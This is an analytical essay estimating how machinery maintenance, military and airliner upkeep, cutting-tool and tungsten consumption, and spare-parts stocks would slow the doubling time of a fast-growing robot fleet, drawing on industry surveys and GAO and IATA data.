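The plants lost 7.8 percent of their planned production time to unplanned downtime. Maintenance problems reportedly caused about a third of that, or 2.5 percent of planned time. An *a* based on real factories' output already reflects this loss. If better maintenance eliminated the full 2.5 percent, a fleet with *a* = 0.80 would reach 0.82 and double in 12.4 months instead of 12.8.

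Calculating *m* from direct spending requires the replacement value of the machinery. The survey did not cover this, but it can be estimated roughly from the $82 billion these industries spent on machinery and equipment in 2016. If they bought that much every year and machines lasted 14 to 25 years (BEA's service lives for machinery in car factories and machinery factories), replacing the stock would cost $1.1 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Direct maintenance of $57.3 billion would then be 2.8 to 5.0 percent of replacement value. Adding the extra costs of faults and failures raises this to 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Using the higher 2021 average for direct maintenance alone gives 4.0 to 7.1 percent. These ranges overlap with the consultants' figures, even though the survey covers different industries.

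### Counting each repair once

A forecaster who takes *m* from one source and *δ* from another can easily subtract the same work twice. SMRP's ratio, for example, includes the cost of replacing machines at the end of their lives, so that a plant can't make its maintenance look cheap by neglecting machines and buying new ones. If a plant reports 4 percent and a quarter of that was spent on replacements, its *m* is 3 percent. Using the full 4 percent alongside a *δ* of 10 percent would count those replacements twice.

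Some firms treat an overhaul or other large repair as investment and others treat it as maintenance, which also makes maintenance figures hard to compare. The consultancy IDCON describes how a manager can split a $100,000 job into three smaller ones to keep it in the maintenance budget, and thinks such choices can easily change reported maintenance by 40 to 50 percent. Refineries also mix the two kinds of work. For the National Academies' *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006), 64 US refineries gave the frequency and cost of about 60 activities that they typically carry out as "repair and replacement".

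If a firm books an overhaul as investment, the growth equation counts it as new machines, although it only restores old ones, so *δ* must include the wear that the overhaul repaired. If the overhaul is counted in *m* instead, *δ* should cover only the wear that remains. Either method works, but combining the lower *m* with the lower *δ* omits the overhaul, and combining the higher *m* with the higher *δ* counts it twice.

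The line between maintenance and ordinary production costs is just as unclear. Armco's mills pressed steel between heavy rolls that wore out and needed regular grinding. The company treated new rolls as a cost of making steel, while the tax authorities wanted them under the repair allowance. A maintenance benchmark for steel could therefore include the rolls or leave them out, and a forecaster who adds consumables separately needs to check which it does to avoid counting the rolls twice.

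Thomas and Weiss point out that the government's input-output tables show what a car maker, for example, pays outside repair firms but not what it spends on its own repair crews. They estimated the cost of in-house work from the wages of maintenance staff, with a mark-up for parts and overheads, and added the purchased repairs. The total was $47.5 billion, not far below their survey estimate.

Binder's growth estimates start from tables of this kind, so they already include outside repairs and spare parts as inputs. In-house repair crews are part of the industry's labour, so a model that replaces all of that labour with robots, and includes the cost of the robots, already accounts for the crews' work. Subtracting a further 5 percent for maintenance would then count most of the same work twice.

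Maintenance slows wear, so official depreciation rates are too low for machines that get less than the usual care. A low maintenance ratio may be a sign of neglect. Moore describes managers who "milk" a plant by cutting maintenance for a few years, which makes their figures look excellent until the machines start failing.

IDCON estimates that a plant can put off maintenance for 12 to 18 months before it suffers the consequences. Delay is usually a mistake in a slow-growing economy, but a fast-growing fleet could gain from it. With *a* = 0.8 and the usual upkeep, resources put into new machines instead of maintenance grow 1.9-fold in a year. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if the machines keep running in the meantime and the postponed work costs less than 1.9 times as much. With *a* = 0.25, resources grow by only about 10 percent in a year, so waiting is worthwhile only if the cost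 of the work rises by less than that.

### Plants that wait for breakdowns

On average, 46 percent of the surveyed plants' machinery maintenance was reactive, 32 percent preventive and 17 percent predictive. Thomas and Weiss split the plants in half by how much they relied on reactive maintenance, then divided the less reactive half by how much predictive maintenance each plant did. The last two columns of the table show the two parts of the less reactive half.

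| Average across simulations | More reactive half | Less reactive half | Less predictive | More predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct maintenance, share of shipments | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Costs of faults and failures, share of shipments | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Unplanned downtime, share of planned time | 10.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Defect rate | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
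| Sales lost to delays | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The less reactive plants spent 82 percent more on maintenance but had 53 percent less downtime and 78 percent fewer defects. Going by the averages, a plant that ships $100 of goods would spend $1.30 more on maintenance and save 30 cents on faults. An idle plant uses no materials, so downtime costs it only its value added, which is about 47 percent of shipments in these industries. The drop in downtime would therefore be worth about $2.60, and the drop in defects up to $1.60. In total, the plant would gain up to about $4 for a net cost of $1.

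By the same calculation, the more predictive plants did worse than those that did more preventive work. Per $100 of shipments, they spent $2.90 more on maintenance and about 10 cents more on faults, while their lower downtime and defects were worth only about $1.10. They also lost more sales to delays. But their average maintenance spending ranged from 0.8 to 7.6 percent of shipments, depending on which plants were in the random sample, so one or two plants may account for much of the extra cost.

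Neither comparison shows what would happen if a given plant changed its methods. The groups are small, with roughly 35 plants in each half and half that number in each of the last two columns, and Thomas and Weiss call the results anecdotal. In the 2020 version of the comparison, the more predictive plants were also much larger, shipping an average of $722 million of goods a year, ten times as much as the less predictive ones. Large plants can afford better machines and staff, either of which could reduce defects without any sensors.

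Frequent breakdowns could also be the cause of reactive maintenance rather than its result, since a plant has to repair machines that fail, whatever its managers would prefer. Old machines would increase both breakdowns and the reactive share of maintenance. Plants may also record faults differently. A plant with sensors may log a slight loss of precision as a fault, while a plant without them logs a fault only when the machine stops. Thomas and Weiss suggest this as one reason why plants that relied more on prediction reported higher fault costs. They add that firms may adopt prediction because their customers are unusually sensitive to delays.

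Thomas and Weiss found that the most reactive quarter of plants had 3.3 times the downtime and 16 times the defect rate of the least reactive quarter. They report that the differences in maintenance-related downtime and extra inventory were statistically significant at the lenient 10 percent level. Together with what engineers know about how failures spread, these results make a fairly good case for planned maintenance over waiting for breakdowns. The case for prediction over a good schedule is much weaker.

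Thomas and Weiss report that managers expected predictive maintenance to cut downtime by 17 percent on average. That is close to the 18.5 percent difference between the more and less predictive plants, but it is not a measured saving. Much of the other evidence is individual cases and personal impressions, which use different measures and give widely different results. A percentage in a sensor maker's brochure is the same kind of evidence, unless the seller also publishes results from similar machines without the sensors.

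### False alarms and the price of sensors

How much prediction saves depends on its false alarms as well as the failures it prevents. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, 50 of which would fail in a year. A breakdown costs $20,000 in repairs and lost output, while a planned repair costs $5,000. A monitoring system catches 45 of the 50 failures in time, but it also flags a tenth of the 950 healthy machines, so 95 of its 140 alarms are false.

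Catching the 45 failures saves $675,000. If workers can dismiss each false alarm with a $1,000 inspection, the 95 false alarms cost $95,000, and the factory gains $580 per machine. If workers instead do the full $5,000 repair each time, the gain falls to $200 per machine. Prediction is worthwhile only if the sensors, software and staff to run them cost less than this gain each year. It is easier to justify on machines that fail often or whose failure stops a whole production line, and harder on cheap machines with spares on hand.

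Even the larger gain would do little to speed up a fleet that already grows fast. If the sensors were free, saving $580 a year on a $100,000 machine would be equivalent to lowering *m* by about 0.6 percentage points. With *δ* at 10 percent and *m* starting at 5 percent, this would shorten the doubling time by three or four days at *a* = 0.8, and by four and a half months at *a* = 0.25.

### A range for *m*

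For ordinary factories, the survey and the consultants' figures support an *m* of about 3 to 6 percent of replacement value. The example fleet's 5 percent is in the upper part of that range. The best plants in heavy industry spend about 2 to 3.5 percent, and the best in the lightest industries spend less than 1 percent. A mixed economy that maintained everything as well as its best plants might spend only 2 percent, though its mines would probably need much more. The table shows how these rates affect growth if *δ* is 10 percent and people reinvest everything.

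| Running upkeep (*m*) | Doubling time at *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time at *a* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (best practice) | 12.2 months | 5.3 years |
| 3% | 12.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 6% | 13.0 months | 7.7 years |
| 18% (lowest of the 11 mines) | 16.0 months | Fleet shrinks |

The gap between ordinary and excellent maintenance amounts to less than a month for a fast fleet and more than two years for a slow one. These rates come from plants on their present schedules and would be higher if the machines ran around the clock.

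## Upkeep of aircraft and military equipment

Aircraft and army trucks are more like mobile robots than most factory machines are, because they move around, carry their own power and work outdoors. They are also the best evidence that a complex machine can cost more to keep than to buy. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, puts the cost of keeping a weapon in service at about 70 percent of its lifetime cost.

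### Lifetime cost and yearly cost

Life-cycle cost is everything an owner spends on a machine, from development to disposal. Sustainment is the part spent on using the machine and keeping it working. For a fighter jet, it includes pilots, mechanics, fuel, spare parts, repairs and upgrades. Mechanics do smaller repairs at the air base and send larger ones to depots, which are big workshops that rebuild equipment.

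If sustainment is 70 percent of the total cost, the owner spends $2.33 on it for every dollar spent on developing and buying the machine. Spread over 30 years, that is about 8 cents a year. The growth rate depends on this yearly figure rather than on the lifetime total.

Not all of these costs would apply to a robot fleet. It has no pilots, growth estimates already include energy as an input to production, and upgrades count as investment. Repair labour still has to be counted, because robots that repair other robots are not building new ones.

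### The F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly. The Pentagon expects the whole programme to cost $1.93 trillion, including $536 billion to develop and buy the jets, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). The remaining $1.39 trillion is for operating them, which is 2.6 times the cost of acquiring them.

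This comparison exaggerates upkeep, because the totals include future inflation and most operating costs come decades after the purchases. The upkeep total also changes whenever planners move the retirement date. In the latest estimate, the Air Force flies its version, the F-35A, until 2083, five years earlier than the end date in a previous estimate.

Yearly costs in constant dollars avoid both problems. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) gives the programme office's estimate that each F-35A will cost $7.4 million a year to sustain from the mid-2030s, in 2012 dollars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More* puts the cost of producing an F-35A with its engine at $78 million, also in 2012 dollars. The estimated yearly sustainment cost is therefore 9.5 percent of the production cost. For the Navy's F-35C it is 9.1 percent. The Marines' F-35B costs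 as much to sustain as the F-35A but $110 million to produce, so its ratio is 6.7 percent.

Actual spending gives a similar figure. GAO reports that the US fleet cost $6.2 billion to operate and support in fiscal 2024. If about 700 jets were in service that year, that is nearly $9 million per jet, or 8 to 9 percent of the $104 million average price of recent orders.

That money did not keep the jets ready to fly, so keeping a fleet in good condition may cost more. The programme office estimated that it needed $9.8 billion for fiscal 2026 and was more than $2 billion short. Spread over 800 jets, the full $9.8 billion would be about 12 percent of the purchase price a year.

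The ratio of yearly cost to purchase price falls again without the costs that robots would not have. If pilots, fuel and upgrades make up 40 percent of the F-35A's yearly cost, which is a rough assumption, the rest is 5.7 percent of the purchase price, near the top of the range for ordinary factories.

### Jets that wait for parts

The F-35's low availability is a more serious warning for a robot fleet than its maintenance bill. In fiscal 2021, US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time. By 2025 this had fallen to 44 percent, and they could perform all their missions only 25 percent of the time. Wear was not the only reason, since Air Force officials attribute part of the latest drop to new jets that arrived with unfinished software.

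The programme office blames years of buying aircraft before building up the depots and parts stocks to support them. Planners underestimated how many spares the fleet would need, and maintainers often waited until parts ran out before ordering more. The fleet grew from about 450 jets to more than 800 in four years, or roughly 15 percent a year. A robot fleet that doubled every year would put far more strain on its repair system.

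A few scarce parts can keep many aircraft on the ground. In 2025 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, found that suppliers had enough capacity to meet demand for 95 percent of the jet's parts but too little for 2 percent, or 48 parts. GAO had already found that some of these, such as the canopy over the cockpit, were among the main reasons jets could not fly. Engine suppliers also use the same factories for new jets and for repairs, so production and upkeep compete for parts.

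Military mechanics often lack the technical data they need. For example, they cannot repair significant corrosion without help from contractors. GAO has warned about access to this data since 2014. The Defense Department also has no complete record of how many spare parts it has bought or where they are.

Weak incentives made matters worse. Between 2020 and 2023 the programme office paid Lockheed Martin over $114 million in bonuses meant to improve readiness and parts supply, but both generally stagnated or declined. The Pentagon's inspector general also faulted the department for not holding the company to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Blames Lockheed for Poor F-35 Maintenance* (2025).

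An economy run by AI could probably avoid several of these failures. It could track every part, reorder before stocks ran out and give every repair robot the same instructions. It would still need enough factories to make the scarce parts and enough workshops to install them.

A robot fleet with *a* = 0.8 when every robot is available, annual losses of 10 percent and the F-35A's full 9.5 percent upkeep would double in 13.7 months. If its robots could work only 44 percent of the time, *a* would fall to 0.35 and doubling would take 4.4 years. Nearly all of the delay comes from lost output rather than repairs. An air force loses less from poor availability because its fighters spend most of their time on the ground anyway.

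Money spent on repair capacity can therefore be worth more than money spent on new machines. The programme office wants an extra $13.7 billion through 2031 to raise availability to 80 percent. The same sum would buy about 130 jets, while reaching the target in a fleet of 800 would make nearly 290 more jets available at any given time. But GAO doubts that suppliers can deliver all the parts needed to reach the target.

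### Airliners

Airliners fly many more hours than fighters and are far more reliable. IATA's *Maintenance Cost data eXchange (MCX)* (2026), a report by the airlines' trade association, covers 2,703 aircraft at 28 airlines in 2024. They flew an average of 9.06 hours a day, or about 3,300 a year, while a fighter typically flies a few hundred a year. Maintenance cost $1,522 per flight hour, or $5.05 million per aircraft over the year. These figures exclude pilots and fuel.

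Engines account for half of the world's spending on airliner maintenance, other components for 18 percent, and airframes for 17 percent. Engine and component work rises with flying hours and the number of flights, while airframe work depends more on age and calendar time.

Upkeep costs seem to rise with use. IATA's *Airline Maintenance Cost Executive Commentary* (2025) puts the previous year's maintenance cost at $4.59 million per aircraft and average flying time at 8.38 hours a day. Daily flying then rose by 8 percent and the cost per aircraft by 10 percent, while the cost per flight hour rose by less than 2 percent. The figures for the two years cover slightly different groups of airlines, so this evidence is only suggestive.

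Airlines rarely disclose what they pay for aircraft, so expressing these costs as a share of purchase price requires assuming a price. If large twin-aisle aircraft cost $150 million and all others average $50 million, the average for the world's active fleet is about $70 million. At that price, annual maintenance would be 7.2 percent of the purchase price in IATA's sample and 5.3 percent worldwide, where $104 billion is spent on 28,221 active aircraft. Both are well below Moore's 12 percent for airlines, which would match IATA's sample only if the aircraft in it cost an average of $42 million.

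In the sample, 98.9 percent of flights left without a technical delay or cancellation. Complex machines can therefore run for long hours without being unavailable as often as the F-35. But the 98.9 percent figure excludes aircraft in storage. Worldwide, more than 1,100 airliners under ten years old were in storage, and 69 percent of them used one family of engines, the PW1000G. Engine problems and a shortage of spare parts had grounded many of them.

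Such shortages also raise costs outside the maintenance budget. AVweb's *Airline Supply Chain Pressures Could Add $11 Billion in 2025 Costs* reports an estimate by IATA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman that supply problems would cost airlines an extra $3.1 billion for maintenance in 2025, $4 billion for leasing extra engines and holding more spare parts, and $4.2 billion for the additional fuel that old aircraft burn.

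### Army trucks

Military trucks are much cheaper to maintain. The US Army has about 65,000 FMTV medium trucks, which cost $4,230 each to maintain in fiscal 2023, according to GAO. The heavier HEMTT cost $6,560. These figures cover parts and depot work but not fuel, drivers or the mechanics in army units.

At rough assumed prices of $250,000 for a new FMTV and $450,000 for a new HEMTT, yearly maintenance costs 1.7 and 1.5 percent of the purchase price, respectively. Adding labour in the same proportion as in process plants raises these ratios to about 2.5 and 2.2 percent.

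These ratios are low partly because Army trucks spend much of their lives parked and work on them is postponed. In 2015, depots overhauled 1,278 of the Army vehicles in GAO's review, but in 2024 they overhauled only 12. They have not overhauled an FMTV for the Army since 2019. The Army wants 90 percent of these trucks to be available, but its support vehicles met their availability goals only about a fifth of the time.

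Even though the Army skipped overhauls, maintenance spending on its ground vehicles rose by about 50 percent between 2015 and 2023, mostly because of parts. Officials said that vehicles in poor condition needed more frequent and more expensive repairs, and that units without the right expertise sometimes paid for repairs that did not work.

### Effect on a robot fleet

The table applies each ratio to a fleet with *a* = 0.8 that reinvests everything and whose robots are always available. One column assumes that a tenth of the machines wear out each year, as in the earlier examples. The other assumes a thirtieth, because military vehicles and aircraft often serve for about 30 years.

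| Fleet and costs included | Yearly upkeep (*m*) | Doubling time, ten-year average life | Doubling time, 30-year average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army medium trucks, parts and repair labour | 2.5% | 12.3 months | 11.2 months |
| F-35A, without pilots, fuel and upgrades | 5.7% | 12.9 months | 11.7 months |
| Airliners, maintenance | 7.2% | 13.2 months | 12.0 months |
| F-35A, all sustainment | 9.5% | 13.7 months | 12.4 months |

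If robots cost as much to maintain as an F-35A, relative to their purchase price, the original example's doubling time of 12.8 months would increase by less than a month. For doubling to take twice as long, running upkeep would have to be 37.5 percent of the purchase price a year, about four times the F-35A's rate.

The last column matters because repairs keep these machines in service for so long. Combining the F-35A's upkeep with a ten-year life counts the repairs that make the aircraft last but leaves out the extra years of service. With a 30-year life, the F-35A's upkeep and replacement together take 12.8 percent of the stock a year, less than the 15 percent in the original example.

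At *a* = 0.25 and with the F-35A's full upkeep, the doubling time is 12.6 years for a ten-year life and 5.7 years for a 30-year life.

### How far the comparison holds

Some of what makes military equipment expensive would not apply to robots built by the million. Low demand makes parts for old vehicles hard to find. The US military's supply agency will not stock some parts for the FMTV, an Army truck, because the Army orders only a few, once or twice a year. When the Army needed a new manufacturer for the truck's door, it did not have the drawings, and reverse-engineering the door took several years. Robot factories would still be making most of the parts their fleet needed, unless the design changed too often. F-35 mechanics have to deal with several configurations of the aircraft, each with its own parts and procedures.

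Aircraft also have to be safe enough to carry people. Airlines replace some engine parts after a set number of flights even if they look sound, and spare parts need certification. The owner of a warehouse robot could let many of its parts run until they failed. Fighters also bear extreme loads, and they are expensive to maintain even without stealth. The F-15EX, a new, non-stealth version of a much older fighter, costs $10.8 million a year to operate and support, in 2020 dollars, according to Defense Daily's *Annual F-15EX Operations and Support Costs Lower Than F-35's, AFLCMC Says*.

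Longer hours would raise robots' upkeep costs. A robot working 150 hours a week runs for 7,800 hours a year, 2.4 times as long as an airliner flies. If upkeep rose in proportion, it would rise from the airliners' 7.2 percent to 17 percent. The fleet with *a* = 0.8 and a ten-year life would then double in 15.7 months, while one with *a* = 0.25 would shrink.

Legs and hands could also make robots need a lot of upkeep. A wheeled truck has few powered joints, but a humanoid has dozens, each with its own motor, gearbox and bearings, and the failure of one may stop the whole robot. If a robot has 30 joints and each fails on average once in ten years of work, the robot breaks down about every four months. The fleet loses less than 1 percent of its working time if another robot can fit a new joint within a day, but a third of it if each repair has to wait two months for a part. With 5 percent running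 upkeep and a ten-year life, the longer wait would lengthen the doubling time from 12.8 months to nearly 22.

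## Cutting tools, dies, molds and other consumables

Factories use up cutting tools, molds, furnace linings and lubricants as they make things, however new their machines are. A young fleet has few worn-out machines to replace, but building each new machine still uses up as many drills and inserts as it would in an economy that wasn't growing. This consumption therefore acts like a percentage cut in the gross production rate.

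### How fast a cutting edge wears out

Lathes and milling machines shape metal by forcing a hard edge through it. The edge is usually part of an insert, a small replaceable tip made of cemented carbide (tungsten carbide grains in a cobalt binder). Most inserts have several edges, so when one gets dull, an operator can turn the insert to a fresh edge instead of replacing it.

The American engineer Frederick Taylor related the life of an edge to cutting speed more than a century ago:

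*VT*ⁿ = *C*

Here *V* is the cutting speed in metres per minute and *T* is the life of the edge in minutes of cutting. *C* is the speed at which an edge lasts one minute, as King Saud University's *Tool Wear and Tool Life* defines it. The exponent *n* depends mainly on the tool material, and 0.25 is a typical value for carbide. At that value, edge life falls with the fourth power of speed. Cutting 20 percent faster divides edge life by 1.2⁴, or 2.07, so the edge lasts about half as long.

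A faster edge also removes more metal per minute, so the number of parts it makes falls by less than its life does. At the higher speed, each edge makes 42 percent fewer parts, so the factory needs 73 percent more edges for the same output.

### The cheapest cutting speed

Cutting faster saves machine time but uses more tools. El-Sherbeeny (2017), in *Machining Centers, Machine Tool Structures and Machining Economics*, finds the speed that minimises the total cost of a part. Set-up and loading cost the same at any speed, so they don't affect which speed is cheapest.

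Let a minute of machine time cost *M*, an edge cost *E*, and changing an edge take *t* minutes. Each minute of cutting costs *M* and also uses up 1/*T* of an edge. The time needed to cut a part is proportional to 1/*V*, so the cost per part is proportional to

[*M* + (*Mt* + *E*)/*T*]/*V*

Taylor's equation gives *T* = (*C*/*V*)^(1/*n*). Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to *V* to zero gives the cheapest edge life:

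*T* = (1/*n* − 1)(*t* + *E*/*M*)

With *n* = 0.25, the first bracket is 3. When machine time becomes more valuable relative to tools, *E*/*M* shrinks, so the lowest-cost edge life gets shorter and the lowest-cost cutting speed rises. More expensive tools have the opposite effect, as *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* also notes.

The table assumes that *C* is 300, an edge costs $5 and changing it takes one minute. Each part needs ten minutes of cutting at 146 metres per minute, and loading takes no time. The $60 rate comes from a milling example in the handbook.

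| Value of machine time | Cheapest edge life | Cutting speed (m/min) | Edges per 100 parts | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 per hour | 33 minutes | 125 | 35 | 5.0 |
| $60 per hour | 18 minutes | 146 | 56 | 5.7 |
| $240 per hour | 6.75 minutes | 186 | 116 | 6.7 |
| So high that tool prices don't matter | 3 minutes | 228 | 213 | 7.0 |

Raising the value of machine time from $60 to $240 an hour doubles the number of cutting edges used per part but increases output by only about 17 percent. At cutting speeds above 228 metres per minute, output falls because changing edges takes more time than the faster cutting saves.

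Robot factories might cut more slowly than today's factories to make each edge last longer, because their machine time could be cheaper. In the fleet with *a* = 0.8, a $300,000 machine tool makes goods worth $240,000 a year, which is $92 an hour if it runs 50 hours a week and $31 an hour if it runs 150. The rate in an ordinary machine shop also covers the operator's wages, which a robot factory doesn't pay, although it does have to pay for its robots.

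### What factories spend on cutting tools

At the cutting speed that minimizes cost, tools and tool changes together make up exactly the fraction *n* of the cost of cutting, whatever the prices. For carbide, *n* is a quarter. In the $60 example, tools alone account for 21 percent. If cutting is half of a machine shop's costs, with the rest going to loading, set-up and inspection, tools would account for about a tenth of the shop's costs.

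The share appears much lower in industry statistics. American shipments of cutting tools totaled $2.56 billion in 2025, according to the trade association AMT. That is 0.08 percent of the $3.2 trillion of goods that the industries in Thomas and Weiss's maintenance survey shipped in 2016. Plants in those industries spent more than 20 times as much on maintaining machinery. Across all manufacturing, including food and fuel, the share is about 0.04 percent, based on October 2025 factory orders in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Full Report on Manufacturers’ Shipments, Inventories and Orders* (2026).

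Much of what factories ship involves no metal cutting, so these percentages understate the share for machined parts. But if tools made up a tenth of machining costs, $2.56 billion of tools would imply only about $25 billion of machining in the whole country, or less than 1 percent of those industries' shipments, which seems far too little. A share of 3 percent would imply about $85 billion, which is more believable.

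### Molds and stamping dies

Injection molding machines force molten plastic into a steel mold, one "shot" at a time, and presses stamp sheet metal between dies, one stroke at a time. Molds and dies wear with each cycle. Excluding repairs, the tooling cost per part is the price of the mold or die divided by the number of parts it makes in its life.

A mold that costs $100,000, makes two parts per shot and lasts a million shots adds 5 cents to the cost of each part. If the factory redesigns the part after 10,000 shots, the same mold adds $5. Long runs of one design therefore lower the cost per part far more than slightly more durable steel does.

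Growth slightly raises spending on molds per part, because factories have to buy molds before they can use them. If a mold lasts one year and output doubles every year, factories spend 39 percent more on molds per part made that year than they would in an economy of constant size, so the 5 cents becomes 7. The extra money pays for mold life that has not yet been used.

### Consumables in metal making

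Molten metal erodes the heat-resistant bricks that line a furnace, and electric arc furnaces burn away their graphite electrodes. Mines crush ore in rotating mills full of steel balls, which wear down as they grind. Rolling mills need lubricants and replacement rolls. Use of all these items rises with the tonnage processed.

A consumable can be a small part of the price of the metal it helps make. If making a ton of steel used up 2 kilograms of electrode at $5 a kilogram, the electrodes would cost $10, just over 1 percent of the price of steel at $800 a ton. Extracting scarcer metals can take far more consumables. S&P Global's *Tungsten Market Report* (2026) models the costs of tungsten mines outside China and finds that those costs depend mostly on labour and the use of chemicals and explosives. Acid has recently overtaken energy as the largest cost of producing some critical minerals, according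 to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Acid prices surged after conflict in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies and China curbed acid exports.

### Tooling in the cost of a robot

The next table estimates how much of a humanoid's production cost goes to tooling and consumables, including those used by parts suppliers. The first column divides up the robot's cost, leaving out electronics, assembly and other items that use few consumables. These shares are assumptions, as are the percentages for molds and materials. For machining, the low figure is 3 percent, which fits the US statistics, and the high figure is 10 percent, which follows from the cheapest cutting speed.

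| Type of cost | Share of the robot's cost | Tooling and consumables within it | Share of the robot's cost that they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machining | 30% | 3–10% | 0.9–3.0% |
| Molding, casting and stamping | 10% | 5–15% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Metals and other materials | 15% | 5–10% | 0.8–1.5% |
| Total | 55% | | about 2–6% |

For the $30,000 robot in Binder's calculations, this comes to about $650 to $1,800. A machine tool contains more machined metal. If machining made up half its cost and the other rows stayed the same, the range would be roughly 3 to 8 percent.

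If consumables took 6 percent of all output on top of the usual upkeep, the doubling time would rise from 12.8 to 13.8 months at *a* = 0.8, and from 6.9 to 8.2 years at *a* = 0.25. These increases are probably too large, because the 5 percent running upkeep in those examples already includes some consumables. Binder's growth estimates need no such deduction, because they already include the tools and chemicals that each industry buys.

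### Could tungsten run short?

Tungsten carbide keeps its hardness at the high temperatures of fast metal cutting. Miners produced about 85,000 metric tons of tungsten in 2025, including 67,000 in China, according to *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. The United States has had no commercial tungsten mine since 2015. S&P Global estimates that cemented carbides account for 64 percent of world tungsten demand and that recycling supplies about 35 percent.

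China imposed export controls on some tungsten products in February 2025. In 2026 it cut its mining quota by 8 percent and limited exports to 15 companies, according to 虎嗅网's *3000亿江西特产全球疯抢，半年涨3倍，美国都急了* (2026). Its exports of ammonium paratungstate (APT), the intermediate product that refiners trade, were 88.8 percent lower in January–July than a year earlier. In late August the United States banned exports of tungsten scrap for a year, which mainly affects buyers in Japan, according to 金融界's *APT国际价格两年涨约9倍，多国调整钨政策，全球钨资源争夺升温* (2026).

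The price of ammonium paratungstate (APT) in Rotterdam rose from $331 per unit (7.93 kilograms of tungsten) at the start of 2025 to about $3,000 in September 2026. Argus' *W prices soften but EU already hit by cost surge* (2026) put Chinese prices at about a third of the European level in August, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China's* (2026) reported that Western prices were nearly four times China's by November. Some Japanese toolmakers have cut production, and a European supplier told Argus that Chinese rivals sell tools for half the price.

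Even this increase adds little to the cost of machining. Carbide is about 70 percent tungsten, according to Argus, so a 10-gram insert contains about 7 grams. That tungsten would have cost 29 cents at the start of 2025 and $2.65 at the September 2026 price. The difference is 12 percent of the price of an insert that sold for $20. The toolmaker Yamawa announced price increases of up to 12 percent from August 2026, according to TechNews' *原料鎢鈷鈦價格狂飆！切削工具大廠 YAMAWA 標準品 8 月全面調漲* (2026), though it also faced higher cobalt and titanium prices. In the $60 example, if edges cost 12 percent more, the machinist would minimise costs by cutting only about 2 percent more slowly.

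Brooks (2026) reports in *Cutting Tool Demand Up Nearly 30%* that US orders for cutting tools in September 2026 were 29.6 percent higher than a year earlier. Even if higher prices explained the whole increase, tools would still cost only about 0.1 percent of the value of the surveyed industries' shipments.

The supply of tungsten is a more serious limit than its price. If cutting tools make up 0.9 to 3 percent of a $30,000 robot's cost and are all $20 inserts, making one robot uses 14 to 45 inserts, which contain about 95 to 315 grams of tungsten. Making a million robots a year would take at most 315 tons. Making the billion a year that Todd thought car factories could produce would take 95,000 to 315,000 tons, more than the world's mines produce each year. Making the machinery in Binder's economy, which is worth about 12 times as much as its robots, would take still more tungsten.

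Mines and refineries cannot expand nearly that fast today. S&P Global counts eleven projects outside China that could add nearly 20,000 tons of tungsten oxide a year by 2030, about 12 percent of 2025 demand. Refining capacity outside China is also scarce, so more ore alone would not be enough. A new APT smelter takes two to three years to build, according to *Global Tungsten Market's Quintuple Dilemma* (2026), from the data firm Shanghai Metals Market. Robot builders might be faster, but they would need to double capacity every year.

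Reserves would also shrink quickly. Saloum puts them at more than 4.7 million tons, enough for 55 years at the present rate of mining but only a little over five years if mining doubled every year. Reserves include only ore that is worth mining, so high prices can enlarge them. S&P Global estimates that an APT price of $36 to $48 per kilogram of tungsten oxide would sustain most current and planned mines outside China. The market price in July 2026 was $340, which leaves plenty of room to mine poorer ore.

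Recycling could provide much more of the supply. A worn-out insert has lost only a sliver of material from its edges, so it still contains nearly all its tungsten. In April 2026 European dealers quoted €100 to €110 a kilogram for scrap inserts, according to SMM's *APT Prices Steady Amid Divided Market Sentiment, Ferrotungsten and Scrap Prices Decline* (2026). But fast growth reduces the share of demand that scrap can meet, because today's scrap comes from a time when factories used fewer tools. Suppose recyclers recover 90 percent of the metal and demand doubles every year. Scrap then meets 45 percent of demand if the metal takes a year to return to use, or 76 percent if it takes three months.

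Toolmakers can also switch to ceramics, tool steels or carbides of other metals such as titanium, though Saloum notes that most substitutes reduce tungsten use rather than eliminate it. Factories can save tungsten with their existing tools by cutting more slowly. With *n* = 0.25, cutting 21 percent more slowly halves the number of edges used per part and takes 26 percent more cutting time. If cutting makes up 15 percent of a robot's cost, the extra time adds at most 4 percent to that cost. But in a fleet that doubles every year, halving the tungsten used in tooling to make each robot offsets only one year of growth.

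## Spare parts for a growing fleet

Waiting for parts can slow a fleet far more than the repairs themselves, as it did with the F-35. Spares prevent the wait, but they use components that could have gone into new machines. Operators of a fast-growing fleet also have to order spares long before they need them.

### How many spares to keep

Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a hip gearbox that fails once every ten years on average, and a replacement takes six months to arrive. About 100 gearboxes fail each year, so about 50 are on order at any time, a quantity inventory planners call the pipeline.

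Without spares, an average of 50 robots would stand idle. With 50 spares, the shelf would still be empty at about half of breakdowns, because failures come at random. If failures are independent, the number of gearboxes in the pipeline follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average of 50, or about 7. Adding a buffer of two standard deviations, or 14 gearboxes, would make a spare available at about 97 percent of breakdowns.

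The target stock is therefore

*S* = *λT* + *z*√(*λT*)

where *λ* is the number of failures per year, *T* is the replenishment time in years and *z* is the number of standard deviations in the buffer. Under the base-stock rule, the owner orders one gearbox each time one fails. The number on the shelf plus the number on order, minus any that robots are waiting for, then always equals *S*, which is 64 in the example. The rule suits expensive parts that seldom fail. Screws are cheaper to order by the box.

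Larger fleets need proportionally smaller buffers. With 100,000 robots, the pipeline holds 5,000 gearboxes and the buffer is 141, which adds 2.8 percent instead of 28 percent.

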